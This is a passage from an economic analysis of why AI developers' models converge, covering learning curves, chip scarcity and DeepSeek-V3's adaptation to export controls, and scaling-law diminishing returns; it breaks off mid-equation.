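The main objection to learning curves is that experience, time and investment usually rise together, so their effects are hard to separate. If cumulative output x grows at a steady rate g, then x ∝ e^(gt), and Wright's formula implies that cost C also falls at a steady rate over time, C ∝ e^(−bgt). *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) notes that Wright's law and a time trend such as Moore's law can therefore both hold at once. Swings in yearly production offer only limited help in separating the effects of experience and time, because a running total smooths them out.

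William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, added in 2014 that causation can also run backwards, since lower prices lead people to buy more. In Nordhaus's model, costs fall at a rate a for reasons unrelated to experience, and demand grows at a rate d for reasons unrelated to price. Each 1% cut in price raises demand by ε%. The exponent that a researcher would measure by comparing cost with cumulative output is then:

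measured b = (a + true b × d) ÷ (a × ε + d)

Suppose nobody learns anything, so the true b is zero. Costs fall by 10% a year because suppliers' parts improve, demand grows by 20% a year, and ε is 1. A researcher would then measure b as 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or one third, and find Wright's curve with a learning rate of 21%, even though no learning occurred.

Investment causes a similar problem. American yards built many Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, during the Second World War. In 1965, Leonard Rapping attributed the large fall in labour per ship to learning. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001) added new data on the yards' equipment and the ships' quality. The estimated learning rate changed considerably once the analysis included equipment, and some of the apparent gain in productivity came from lowering quality. Arrow's definition counts part of the contribution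 of new equipment as learning, because the equipment embodies what its makers had learned. But a rival could have bought the same equipment without having built any ships.

*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) used wartime production to answer Nordhaus. Battlefield needs drove demand for weapons, so low prices had little influence on how many the military ordered. Production also rose steeply and then fell, which made experience easier to distinguish from time. Monthly output of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labour needed per car kept falling as the total number built rose.

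Their three datasets give the following results, with exponents converted here into learning rates:

| Wartime data | Learning rate, ignoring time | Learning rate, allowing for a time trend | Share of the cost decline due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of more than 500 military products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
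| Contract prices paid by the War Department | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Overall, Lafond and colleagues attribute roughly half of the decline to experience and half to other improvements that came with time. The evidence is strongest for labour. In the contract data, the effect of experience lost statistical significance when the analysis included a time trend, and disappeared when each branch of the department had its own trend. The results also depend on guesses about how much each factory had produced before the war, although only implausible guesses raise the share due to time above about 70%.

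Other evidence supports a role for experience. Adding a time trend to Irwin and Klenow's analysis lowered the average learning rate only from 20% to 18%, though the rate for one generation of chips fell from 18% to 1%. A trend that makes production steadily cheaper also can't easily explain why labour hours rose at Lockheed. Nordhaus's objection therefore justifies lowering the usual learning rates, perhaps by half, but not dismissing them.

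Lafond and colleagues found no consistent spillovers, whereas Irwin and Klenow found them in memory chips. But Lafond and colleagues measured outside experience by total war spending, so they tested whether a tank factory learned from all military production, including bombers and uniforms. Their result is little evidence about whether it learned from other tank factories. Irwin and Klenow's estimate is more relevant to rival AI developers, who make similar products.

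Experience also does not always lower costs. The National Academies list American and French nuclear reactors among the technologies whose costs rose with experience. Most of the wartime factories made fixed designs. Boeing, for instance, built nearly 7,000 B-17 bombers and changed the design little after the first 134. AI developers replace their products several times a year, so a learning rate from wartime production may not apply to them.

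### Experience curves for AI

Recent work on AI costs has mostly tracked prices over time, which leaves it open to Nordhaus's objection. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* estimates that token prices halved every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, while prices of flagship models did not fall steadily. To halve costs every 1.10 years on a 20% learning curve, an industry would have to increase its cumulative output about sevenfold each year. A young industry could conceivably grow that fast, but a fit to calendar time can't show that experience caused the price declines.

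A second set of figures fits a 20% curve much less well. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) cites a venture-capital firm's estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance fell from $60 to $0.06 per million tokens between November 2021 and late 2024. On a 20% curve, a thousandfold fall would require 31 doublings of cumulative output, or a two-billion-fold increase. Either developers learn much faster than aircraft makers did, or most of the fall had other causes. The firm lists six causes, including better chips, lower-precision arithmetic, smaller models that match larger ones, and lower profit margins. Developers' experience could explain some of these, but better chips come mostly from suppliers, and lower profit margins involve no technical progress.

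A convincing experience curve for AI would need each developer's actual costs at a fixed level of capability and a count of its past runs or experiments. Developers publish neither in full, and they did much of their early work before outsiders began tracking it. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that missing early production can seriously distort the estimated curve, especially for products whose output grows slowly.

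Evidence on spillovers between AI developers is less formal. *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1* draws on Brundage's experience at OpenAI. After each advance there, other companies matched the performance within a few years at most, and typically within months. They usually spent far less, because they could use techniques published by researchers around the world. In Brundage's account, the companies with the most computing power later applied these savings to their own next training runs. This pattern suggests a high s, but the evidence is one former insider's recollection, and chips also became cheaper while the followers were catching up.

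### What the learning account predicts

If most learning is private, the developer with the most relevant experience should lead for years, and its growing sales should protect that lead. If spillovers are large, experience should be a poor predictor of who is ahead, at least among companies that can use the shared knowledge. Meta's weak results in 2025 suggest that years of training large models don't secure a lead. If experience also fails to carry over between generations, as with most DRAM, the lead should change mostly when new kinds of model appear, such as the first reasoning models.

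The time followers need to catch up depends on s and on how fast experience grows. In the earlier example, the leader has 100 units and the follower has 10. If both firms' cumulative output doubles every six months, the follower reaches the leader's present cost after 20 months when s is zero, eight months when s is 0.3, and five months when s is 0.5. The learning rate doesn't change these times because it affects both firms equally. The open-weight lag of four to six months is therefore compatible with strong spillovers, but also with weaker spillovers and faster growth in experience, so we can't infer s from the lag alone.

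The clearest test would come if followers stopped learning from leaders, for instance because leaders published less, kept their staff and blocked rivals from training on their models' outputs. Suppose s has been 0.5 and drops to zero for all new work, while both firms keep what they have already learned. The follower's cost rises from 1.20 times the leader's to 1.41 times after six months and 1.62 times after a year, then gradually approaches 2.1 times. The follower's own costs would still fall, by about 5% in the first six months instead of 20%, so falling prices at a follower don't prove that it is still learning from the leader.

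## Scarcity: how a shortage of chips could redirect innovation

Unlike the learning account, which depends on what a developer has already done, the scarcity account depends on what it lacks. Economists have debated the underlying idea since 1932, when John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* that a rise in the price of one input to production relative to the others is "itself a spur to invention", and that the new inventions will tend to use less of the more expensive input. Economists call this induced innovation, and the scarcity account applies it to chips.

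### When scarcity should encourage invention

Historians have used the idea to explain why some countries industrialised faster than others. *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu, 2010) reviews two well-known examples. H. J. Habakkuk argued in 1962 that American manufacturers mechanised faster than British ones in the 19th century because labour was scarcer in the United States. Robert Allen later argued that labour-saving machines such as the spinning jenny were profitable in high-wage Britain and therefore spread there much faster than in France or India.

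The economist W. E. G. Salter objected in 1960 that firms care about total cost and welcome a saving on any input. Suppose a developer spends $60 million a year on chips and $40 million on staff. A technique that saves $5 million of chip time is worth as much as one that saves $5 million of wages, whatever chips cost the year before. A higher chip price can still raise the reward for cutting chip use by a given percentage. A 10% cut saves this developer $6 million, and would save $12 million if the price doubled and the developer kept using as many chips. But it would probably use fewer, which would reduce the saving.

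Nathan Rosenberg, an economic historian, replied in 1969 that inventors can't search everywhere at once. A strike, a wartime shortage or one slow part of a machine gives them a definite problem to work on. Chips that sit idle until data reaches them are this kind of problem. A shortage might therefore change the direction of research even if firms value all savings equally. On Rosenberg's view, though, engineers who work on one bottleneck may neglect others, so a shortage doesn't necessarily increase total invention.

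Acemoglu worked out when scarcity encourages technological progress and when it discourages it. In the main model, a company that supplies technology chooses its level, θ, to maximise:

G(L, Z, θ) − C(θ)

G is output before the cost of the technology, and it depends on labour L, other inputs Z and the technology θ. C is the cost of developing the technology. A fall in L leads the company to choose a higher θ if ∂²G/∂L∂θ is negative, meaning that better technology reduces the marginal product of labour, the output that one more worker would add. A machine that takes over workers' tasks can have this effect. A tool that makes each worker more productive usually has the opposite effect, and a labour shortage then discourages investment in it because there are fewer workers to use it.

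In one of Acemoglu's examples, technology shifts tasks from labour to machines, and the company's best level of technology is θ = 1 − L^(1/3), where L is the amount of labour. If labour falls from 1/64 of a unit to 1/125, θ rises from 0.75 to 0.80. Output may still fall, because better technology may not make up for the missing workers.

Better training methods usually act as a multiplier on compute, since a method that halves the operations needed makes each chip as useful as two. Acemoglu's analysis covers multipliers like this. With compute in the place of labour, and assuming that doubling every input doubles output, a shortage encourages such methods only if:

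spending on compute ÷ spending on other inputs < (1 − σ) ÷ σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero if production needs the inputs in fixed proportions, and above one if they are good substitutes. If σ is 0.5, the condition holds only when compute makes up less than half of total spending. For a developer that spends twice as much on compute as on everything else, σ must be below one third. If σ is one or more, the condition never holds.

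The condition is strict because a shortage has two opposing effects. It makes extra computing power more valuable, but it also leaves the developer with fewer chips that a new method could make more efficient. A method that saves 10% frees 10,000 chips at a company with 100,000 but only 200 at a company with 2,000, though both might spend the same amount to develop it. The company with fewer chips therefore has a stronger reason to invent only if it has no good alternative to compute.

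### What happened in cotton and energy

The American Civil War is an unusually clean test because it cut off an input for reasons unrelated to technology. Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, studied its effect on British cotton mills, which bought 77% of their raw cotton from the United States in 1860 and 17% from India. The Union navy began blockading Southern ports in 1861, and the mills' output fell by as much as half. India was the main alternative supplier, but its cotton was dirty and had small seeds that clung to the fibres. The saw gins that removed seeds from American cotton tended to cut the Indian fibres.

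Hanlon sorted British patents from 1855 to 1876 by type of machine. Three types dealt with the main problems of Indian cotton by removing seeds, opening the compressed fibres and cleaning out dirt. Hanlon compared them with 19 other types of machine for preparing and spinning fibres. The three types accounted for 4–6% of these patents before the war and more than 15% at the peak in 1863, before falling back to 6% by 1867. Patents for weaving and finishing didn't rise during the war, and neither did patents outside textiles, so a general boom in invention can't explain the change.

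The new designs also reached the factories. Dobson & Barlow, a leading maker of textile machines, went through four gin designs in four years. During the war it took orders to alter at least 1,085 carding machines, which clean and straighten fibres. Its surviving records from the months just before the war show none. Hanlon estimates that waste from processing Indian cotton fell by 19–30% between 1862 and 1868.

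These inventions made an inferior substitute more useful, whereas a simple reading of Hicks would predict inventions that helped mills use less American cotton. Hanlon explains this with a later theory of Acemoglu's, in which inventors focus on the input whose market is growing, provided it can replace the scarce one fairly easily. Prices support this explanation. Indian cotton became cheaper relative to American cotton early in the war, but its relative price recovered from late 1862 onward, even though it was still much more plentiful than before. The markets for Brazilian and Egyptian cotton were too small to attract much invention, and both stayed relatively cheap. In AI, the closest parallel would be developers learning to get more out of the inferior chips they can still buy.

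The evidence from energy is less clean but covers a longer period. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (1999) examined American patents from 1970 to 1994 in 22 fields, including solar power and the reuse of industrial waste heat. He related each field's share of all patents to energy prices, government research spending and the usefulness of existing knowledge, which he estimated from how often later patents cited earlier ones. Higher energy prices and more useful knowledge both strongly increased a field's share of patents. But in most fields patenting peaked in the late 1970s, even though energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp suggests that diminishing returns may explain the early peak. If the same happens in AI, the effect of a chip shortage on innovation would weaken as developers use up the easier savings.

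A shortage may also change what people invent without making them invent more. *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change* found that technical progress cut the total cost of buying and running an air conditioner by half, and that of a water heater by about a fifth. The overall rate of innovation seemed not to depend on energy prices, but its direction did. This fits Rosenberg's argument well, and it means that a chip shortage could lead to large savings in compute while slowing other kinds of progress.

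### Fewer chips also mean fewer experiments

AI researchers need chips to test ideas for saving chips, whereas British inventors could design a better gin for Indian cotton without using American cotton. A chip shortage therefore makes ways to save chips both more valuable and harder to find. The net effect depends partly on how well researchers can make up for missing experiments with more careful thought.

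Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this. Their main interest was whether AI systems could rapidly improve AI software without more chips, but a developer with many researchers and few chips faces a similar problem. They combined research compute and labour in a standard formula:

research effort = (γ × compute^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × labour^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

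γ sets the relative importance of compute. This σ describes research, so it can differ from the σ in Acemoglu's condition, which describes production.

Suppose compute and labour are equally important (γ = 0.5), and a developer loses three-quarters of its research compute but keeps all its staff. The formula gives these results:

| σ | Research effort that remains | Staff needed to make up the loss |
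|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 58% | 2.1 times as many |
| 1 | 50% | 4 times as many |
| 0.89 | 49% | 5.3 times as many |
| 0 | 25% | No number is enough |

At the top of the table, a company can make up for a shortage of compute by hiring more researchers, while at the bottom, extra researchers achieve nothing because they have no compute to work with. Tadepalli's formula for software progress, in which labour and compute have fixed exponents, assumes that σ is exactly one.

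Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from companies' choices. If labour and compute are good substitutes, a company should shift strongly towards compute when chips become cheap relative to wages. The two researchers gathered 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The baseline estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes.

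An alternative version gave almost the opposite answer. Useful experiments may have to grow as models do, so Whitfill and Wu replaced research compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. Models grew so quickly that these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though each operation became cheaper. This version's estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

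Neither estimate is secure. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, the baseline figure fell from 2.58 to 0.89. A figure below one means that labour and compute are complements rather than substitutes, yet they call their results qualitatively similar in all their checks.

The alternative version has a deeper problem because Whitfill and Wu lacked data on research compute and set it at one third of training compute for every company and year. That assumption holds the number of full-scale experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, which can push the estimate of σ towards zero. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed. The assumed ratio also fits poorly with Denain and Wu's finding that final training runs use only a minority of R&D compute.

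Economists haven't settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experimental compute as a possible bottleneck, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves the question to future research.

The alternative version does suggest how a developer with few chips could keep making progress. In that version, progress depends on research compute relative to the size of the final run. A company with a quarter of a rival's chips can run as many full-scale experiments as the rival if it also trains its model with a quarter of the compute. It can get more out of its compute by learning from small trials, if the results carry over to large models. The shortage hurts most when the company tries to match the rival's largest models.

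### How DeepSeek adapted to restricted chips

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is the most closely studied example of AI development under a chip shortage. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the export controls that the United States introduced in October 2022. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, the company's engineers explain how the chip's limits shaped the model (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). Nvidia had cut the speed of NVLink, the connection between chips in the same server, from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek's network design could in theory have linked 16,384 chips, but the engineers report that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number to just over 2,000.

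Slow connections are a particular problem for a mixture of experts, because chips must send each token's data to the chips that store the chosen experts and then collect the results. DeepSeek (2024) reports a ratio of computation to communication of about one to one for the model, so chips that did these jobs in turn would spend about half their time waiting.

The engineers made several changes to reduce this delay:

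- They avoided tensor parallelism, a way of splitting single calculations across chips, during training because it depends heavily on fast NVLink connections.
- They wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that lets chips compute on one batch of data while they exchange data for another.
- They limited each token to experts on at most four servers, although the experts were spread over eight. Data crosses the slower network to each of those servers once, and NVLink then passes it to the right chips.
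- They assigned 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to managing communication.

The last change made about 15% of each chip's processing units unavailable for the model's calculations. DeepSeek asked chipmakers to build separate hardware for the task those units were doing instead.

Zhao and colleagues explicitly give the slower NVLink as the reason for avoiding tensor parallelism, which makes this the clearest case of a design choice that followed from the controls. The server limit is a weaker case, because sending fewer copies over the slower network between servers would have made sense on unrestricted chips too. On the H800, NVLink carries data about four times as fast in each direction as a chip's connection to other servers. At full NVLink speed, it would be about nine times as fast.

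Low-precision training has even less to do with the restrictions. DeepSeek performed most of V3's calculations with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed and also saves memory. But the chips rounded intermediate sums too coarsely, with an error of nearly 2% in one test. To preserve accuracy, the engineers scaled numbers in small groups and regularly moved partial sums to more precise parts of the chip. Zhao and colleagues report that they tested the method on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before using it for V3, and that the loss of accuracy relative to 16-bit training stayed below 0.25%. The rounding problem affects the whole generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H800, and Nvidia's software already supported 8-bit training, so a company with unrestricted chips could also have trained this way and would have faced much the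 same problem.

The largest saving came from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which DeepSeek had already tested in its previous model, V2. Because this design uses only some of the model's parameters for each token, training V3 took about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters. That is nearly a tenfold difference, whereas 8-bit arithmetic can at best double the speed. The work on communication mostly recovered time that slow connections would otherwise have wasted. V3 is therefore good evidence that a shortage changed how DeepSeek's engineers built and trained a model, but much weaker evidence that the restrictions caused most of the savings.

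### What the $5.576 million covers

DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.576 million is the 2.788 million chip-hours it used multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000, and the final stages took 5,000.

The number of chip-hours is plausible. Training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, at 250 billion operations per token, took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Dividing by the pretraining chip-hours gives about 390 trillion operations per second for each chip, or 39% of the H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers. Denain and Wu assume that developers usually achieve 15% to 35%. V3's speed would be hard to reach with 16-bit arithmetic alone, but it is under 20% of the chip's 8-bit peak.

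DeepSeek states that the $5.576 million excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also excludes staff costs. If V3's final run took the same share of R&D compute spending as at the companies Denain and Wu studied (9.6% to 22.6%), DeepSeek's total R&D compute spending would have been roughly $25 million to $58 million. This is only a rough guide, since DeepSeek may divide its compute differently. But savings prompted by a shortage are cheap to find only if the experiments behind them are cheap, and the $5.576 million doesn't include the cost of those experiments.

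### Did export controls spur the savings?

DeepSeek's success started a debate about American policy in January 2025. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may have sped up China's progress. American companies with plenty of compute felt little pressure to use it efficiently, while Chinese engineers knew they couldn't succeed just by adding more chips. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) makes the narrower claim that constraints, some of them imposed by the United States, encouraged kinds of innovation that richer companies had neglected. It adds that DeepSeek still needed highly sophisticated chips, which it obtained through gaps and delays in the controls.

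Critics of this view question whether DeepSeek was short of chips when it developed its methods. Heim and Huang, writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk, argue that the export controls had little effect until October 2023, when the United States also banned sales of the H800 to China. They think the H800 served DeepSeek about as well as the unrestricted H100. DeepSeek had built a cluster of 10,000 of Nvidia's earlier A100s, and Heim and Huang cite reports that it had 50,000 H800s. They think a company may need to start with many chips to learn how to use them efficiently.

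The judgement that the H800 was about as good as the H100 doesn't contradict the engineers' account. The restricted chip may have performed well partly because DeepSeek had designed its training around the slow connections. The point about the A100s is harder to answer, because if DeepSeek found its best methods through experiments on a large cluster it bought before the controls, those methods came at least partly from having plenty of chips.

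RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, adds that efficiency was improving anyway. Over 12 years, better algorithms had halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, and American companies were also producing smaller, cheaper models. (Heim also co-wrote the ChinaTalk piece, so the two are not independent.) Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a DeepSeek competitor, made a similar argument in a January 2025 essay supporting the controls, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He estimated that the cost of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" on training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Amodei judged V3 to be close in performance to American models 7 to 10 months older. He therefore considered V3's cost at best in line with the trend.

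The public doesn't have the figures needed to tell whether V3 was on trend. Suppose Sonnet cost $20 million and V3 followed ten months later. At Amodei's rate of decline, an equally capable model should then have cost $6.3 million, close to DeepSeek's figure. If Sonnet cost $30 million and costs fell only as fast as RAND estimated, the model should have cost $12.6 million, and DeepSeek's figure is less than half of that. Amodei also considered V3 the weaker model, which would make its low cost less impressive.

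Scarcity could have played a part even if DeepSeek matched the trend perfectly. The trend combines many separate inventions, some of which may have come from developers who were short of compute. The industry as a whole kept becoming more efficient, but we can't tell from the trend what DeepSeek would have done with more chips.

RAND also argues that if scarcity produced better innovation, startups with little compute would be leading the field. This is a good argument against the view that a shortage is an advantage overall, but a poor one against the University of Virginia's narrower claim, because a shortage can direct engineers to neglected problems and still leave them behind. British mills, for example, improved their machines during the cotton shortage while producing far less cloth.

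DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, provided evidence for the critics. In remarks that Heim and Huang quote, he estimated that his side needed twice the computing power of its foreign rivals to get the same results, and twice again because it used data less efficiently, or four times as much in total. By that estimate, the shortage had not yet made Chinese developers more efficient than their rivals. Liang also said that money had never been the company's problem, unlike "the embargo on high-end chips". That remark is some evidence against the idea that the controls helped, though a founder has reasons to stress an outside obstacle.

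Savings can also fail to narrow the gap between companies. Suppose a leader has ten times as many chips as a follower, and the follower invents a method that triples what each chip can do. The leader's advantage falls to 3.3 times. If the follower publishes the method and the leader adopts it, the advantage returns to ten times. Heim and Huang point out, as Brundage observed at OpenAI, that companies with more chips can use such savings to build stronger models. For scarcity to produce lasting convergence in capability, followers would have to keep making savings that leaders can't use or haven't yet copied.

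The narrow version of the scarcity account therefore has some support, mostly from DeepSeek's own description of its engineering. The stronger claim is that the controls made Chinese developers more efficient than they would have been with more chips. No evidence for this claim separates the effect of the controls from the general trend.

### What would show that scarcity was the cause

A convincing test would copy Hanlon's design. It would compare methods that save a restricted resource with methods that save something else, before and after a restriction, at companies that the restriction affected and companies that it did not. Suppose that before October 2022, 5% of new training methods at both Chinese and American developers dealt with slow connections between chips. Suppose the share later rose to 14% in China and 8% in the United States. The American rise of three points would reflect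 a general growth of interest, perhaps because models had become larger. The other six points of the Chinese rise would be the estimated effect of the controls. (These figures are invented.)

Changes in the export rules offer a sharper test of whether scarcity directs invention. After the United States banned the H800, Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's H20, which RAND describes as 6.7 times slower than the H100 at computation but strong in memory bandwidth. If scarcity directs invention, developers who switched to the H20 should have turned to methods that save computation, even if those methods read more from memory. If they followed the general trend instead, their priorities should have changed in much the same way as those of companies with unrestricted chips.

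The comparison should also include small developers outside China, such as the French company Mistral, which can buy any chip it can afford. If these developers make the same inventions as Chinese ones, limited budgets explain the inventions better than export controls do. The end of a shortage provides another test. In Britain, patents for machines suited to Indian cotton fell back to their earlier share within two years of the end of the war. A developer that gains access to plenty of chips should likewise put less effort into saving them.

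The main obstacle is secrecy. American companies publish fewer of their methods than DeepSeek does, so counting published papers would exaggerate the difference between them. RAND notes that the leading companies may already have made similar discoveries and kept them private. Researchers would need records of when each company first tested a method, not just when it first released a model using it, because by then the company could have learned the method from someone else.

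## Shared limits: why independent developers can arrive at similar models

Two developers can build similar models even if neither learns from the other and neither is short of chips. According to the shared-limits account, they face almost the same engineering problem. Their designs would be alike because the problem has few good solutions. Because extra spending brings ever smaller gains, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would also stay fairly close to the leader in ability.

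### The limits that developers share

Hardware affects a model's design even when the developer has plenty of it. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes the DeepMind experiments that led to a model called Chinchilla. The researchers used slightly fewer layers than earlier research recommended because shallower models ran faster on their hardware. Another team with similar chips would have had the same reason to use fewer layers, even without knowing about Chinchilla.

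Memory bandwidth is another shared limit. It usually constrains how fast a chip generates text, so all developers benefit from shrinking the parameters or the KV cache. A rich company can buy more chips than a poor one, but if both use the same type, each chip has the same ratio of memory bandwidth to arithmetic speed.

Developers also collect much of their text from the same public websites, and they all pretrain models to predict the next token. According to a theorem in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026), ideal training will recover the true next-token probabilities of the training text if the model is flexible enough to represent them, whatever its internal design. A less flexible model will end up with the closest approximation it can represent. Two very different architectures that learn from the same text therefore have the same target. The theorem doesn't cover reinforcement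 learning, where each developer picks its own tasks and graders.

Finally, developers face similar demands from customers, who want correct answers quickly and cheaply and compare models on the same benchmarks. Every developer therefore has a reason to work on popular uses such as coding and to keep its models cheap to serve.

### Why ten times the compute buys so little

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

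L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because it comes from the unpredictability of the text. The reducible loss is the sum of A/N^α, the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β, the penalty for training on a limited amount of text.

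Training takes about C = 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed budget must trade parameters against tokens. The best split is where 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens would lower the loss equally, which means αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Combining this with C = 6ND shows that N should grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Both penalties then shrink at the same rate:

reducible loss ∝ C^(−γ), where γ = αβ ÷ (α + β)

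Hoffmann and colleagues published exponents of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, which make γ about 0.154. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.154), or 0.70, a cut of only 30%, and a hundred times the compute cuts it by about half. So a follower with equally good methods and a tenth of the leader's compute has a reducible loss about 1.4 times the leader's.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) revised the exponents in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They reconstructed 240 of the original results from a chart and found that the published formula fitted them poorly. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents had made the fit worse. With the corrected values, 0.348 for α and 0.366 for β, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 34%, and halving that loss takes about 49 times the compute rather than 91.

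Other refits give similar results. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) set the two exponents equal and estimated both at 0.353, which implies a cut of 33%. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) argue in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that the formula fits poorly. They replaced it with a more flexible statistical model, which gave a γ of 0.16 and a cut of 31%. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three refits reuse data from Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments.

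The remaining gains look even smaller in absolute terms. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected values, the formula gives it a loss of 1.97, of which 1.82 is irreducible. Ten times the compute would lower the total only to 1.92. But a small change in loss can matter a great deal to users, since most of the loss comes from ordinary words and very little from the few tokens that determine whether a calculation is right.

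### Does every developer face the same curve?

Diminishing returns are a shared limit only if developers can't easily escape them. Some evidence suggests that the data largely determine the exponents. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found similar exponents for ordinary language models, which write token by token, and diffusion models, which refine a whole passage in several steps. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) fitted the same formula to models trained on biological cell data and found much larger exponents, 0.81 and 0.57. With these exponents, ten times the compute would cut the reducible loss by 54%. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives the exponents mathematically from the structure of the training data.

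Barkeshli and colleagues tested this more directly by training small transformers on text of varying complexity. The exponent for model size was about 0.98 on artificial text in which each token depended only on the one before it, and about 0.5 on real web text. Setting up the network differently also appeared to raise the exponent on real text from about 0.35 to 0.5, although they call this result preliminary. Better optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters, may have less effect on the exponent. In one set of results that *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reviews, they lowered the loss at every scale but left the exponent unchanged.

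A developer might therefore find a method that makes extra compute more valuable, and some algorithms do save more at larger scales. Nobody can be very sure how the curve continues, either. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted curves to four published sets of training runs and extended them to 300 times the largest run. Curves that matched the existing data equally well gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) likewise found that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the fitted and predicted runs grew. The 30% figure describes the models Hoffmann and colleagues trained reasonably well, but it is a much weaker guide to the largest models of 2026.

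The formula also shows how a shared limit can lead developers to a shared design. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that when α and β are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters barely changes with the budget. On the corrected fit, it is about 20 tokens per parameter for both large and small budgets. Serving costs then push all developers toward a higher ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers train smaller models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run.

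### Shrinking gaps, with one large assumption

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, used diminishing returns to predict convergence in capability. In their model, a leader and a follower both start with a training budget of $1,000. The follower never raises its budget, while the leader's grows 3.57-fold a year. Cheaper hardware gives both of them 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. Effective compute, which counts both raw operations and better algorithms, grows 3.92-fold a year for the follower and 14-fold for the leader. After t years, the gap between their losses is:

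gap = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

The 0.85 is the reducible loss both start with. The gap peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, then shrinks to 0.09 by year ten, even though the leader is then spending more than 300,000 times as much as the follower. The leader's budget couldn't keep growing at this rate for long, since it would exceed $100 trillion by year 20. But Gundlach and colleagues found that slowing the leader's spending after five years had little effect on the gap.

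The follower's access to better algorithms matters much more. If the follower had cheaper hardware but none of the algorithmic progress, the gap after ten years would be 0.49 under the same equation, more than five times as large. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't bring the follower close to the leader within a decade. The follower must also learn the leader's algorithms or discover equally good ones.

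Gundlach and colleagues' data give mixed support for their theoretical model. The gap between the best available AI system and the best one priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens shrank on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. When they compared systems by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow, and they called the results inconclusive. They also doubt that their theoretical model applies to reinforcement learning and artificial training data, from which AI systems can learn skills that human text doesn't contain.

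### Why the measure decides whether the gap closes

A year later, the same three researchers and two colleagues showed that the prediction depends on how one measures capability (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, 2026). Let P(C) be a model's score at effective compute C, and assume that more compute never lowers the score. The follower's effective compute grows by a factor of a each year and the leader's by a larger factor, b, with both factors above one. If both start at C₀, the gap after t years is:

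P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀)

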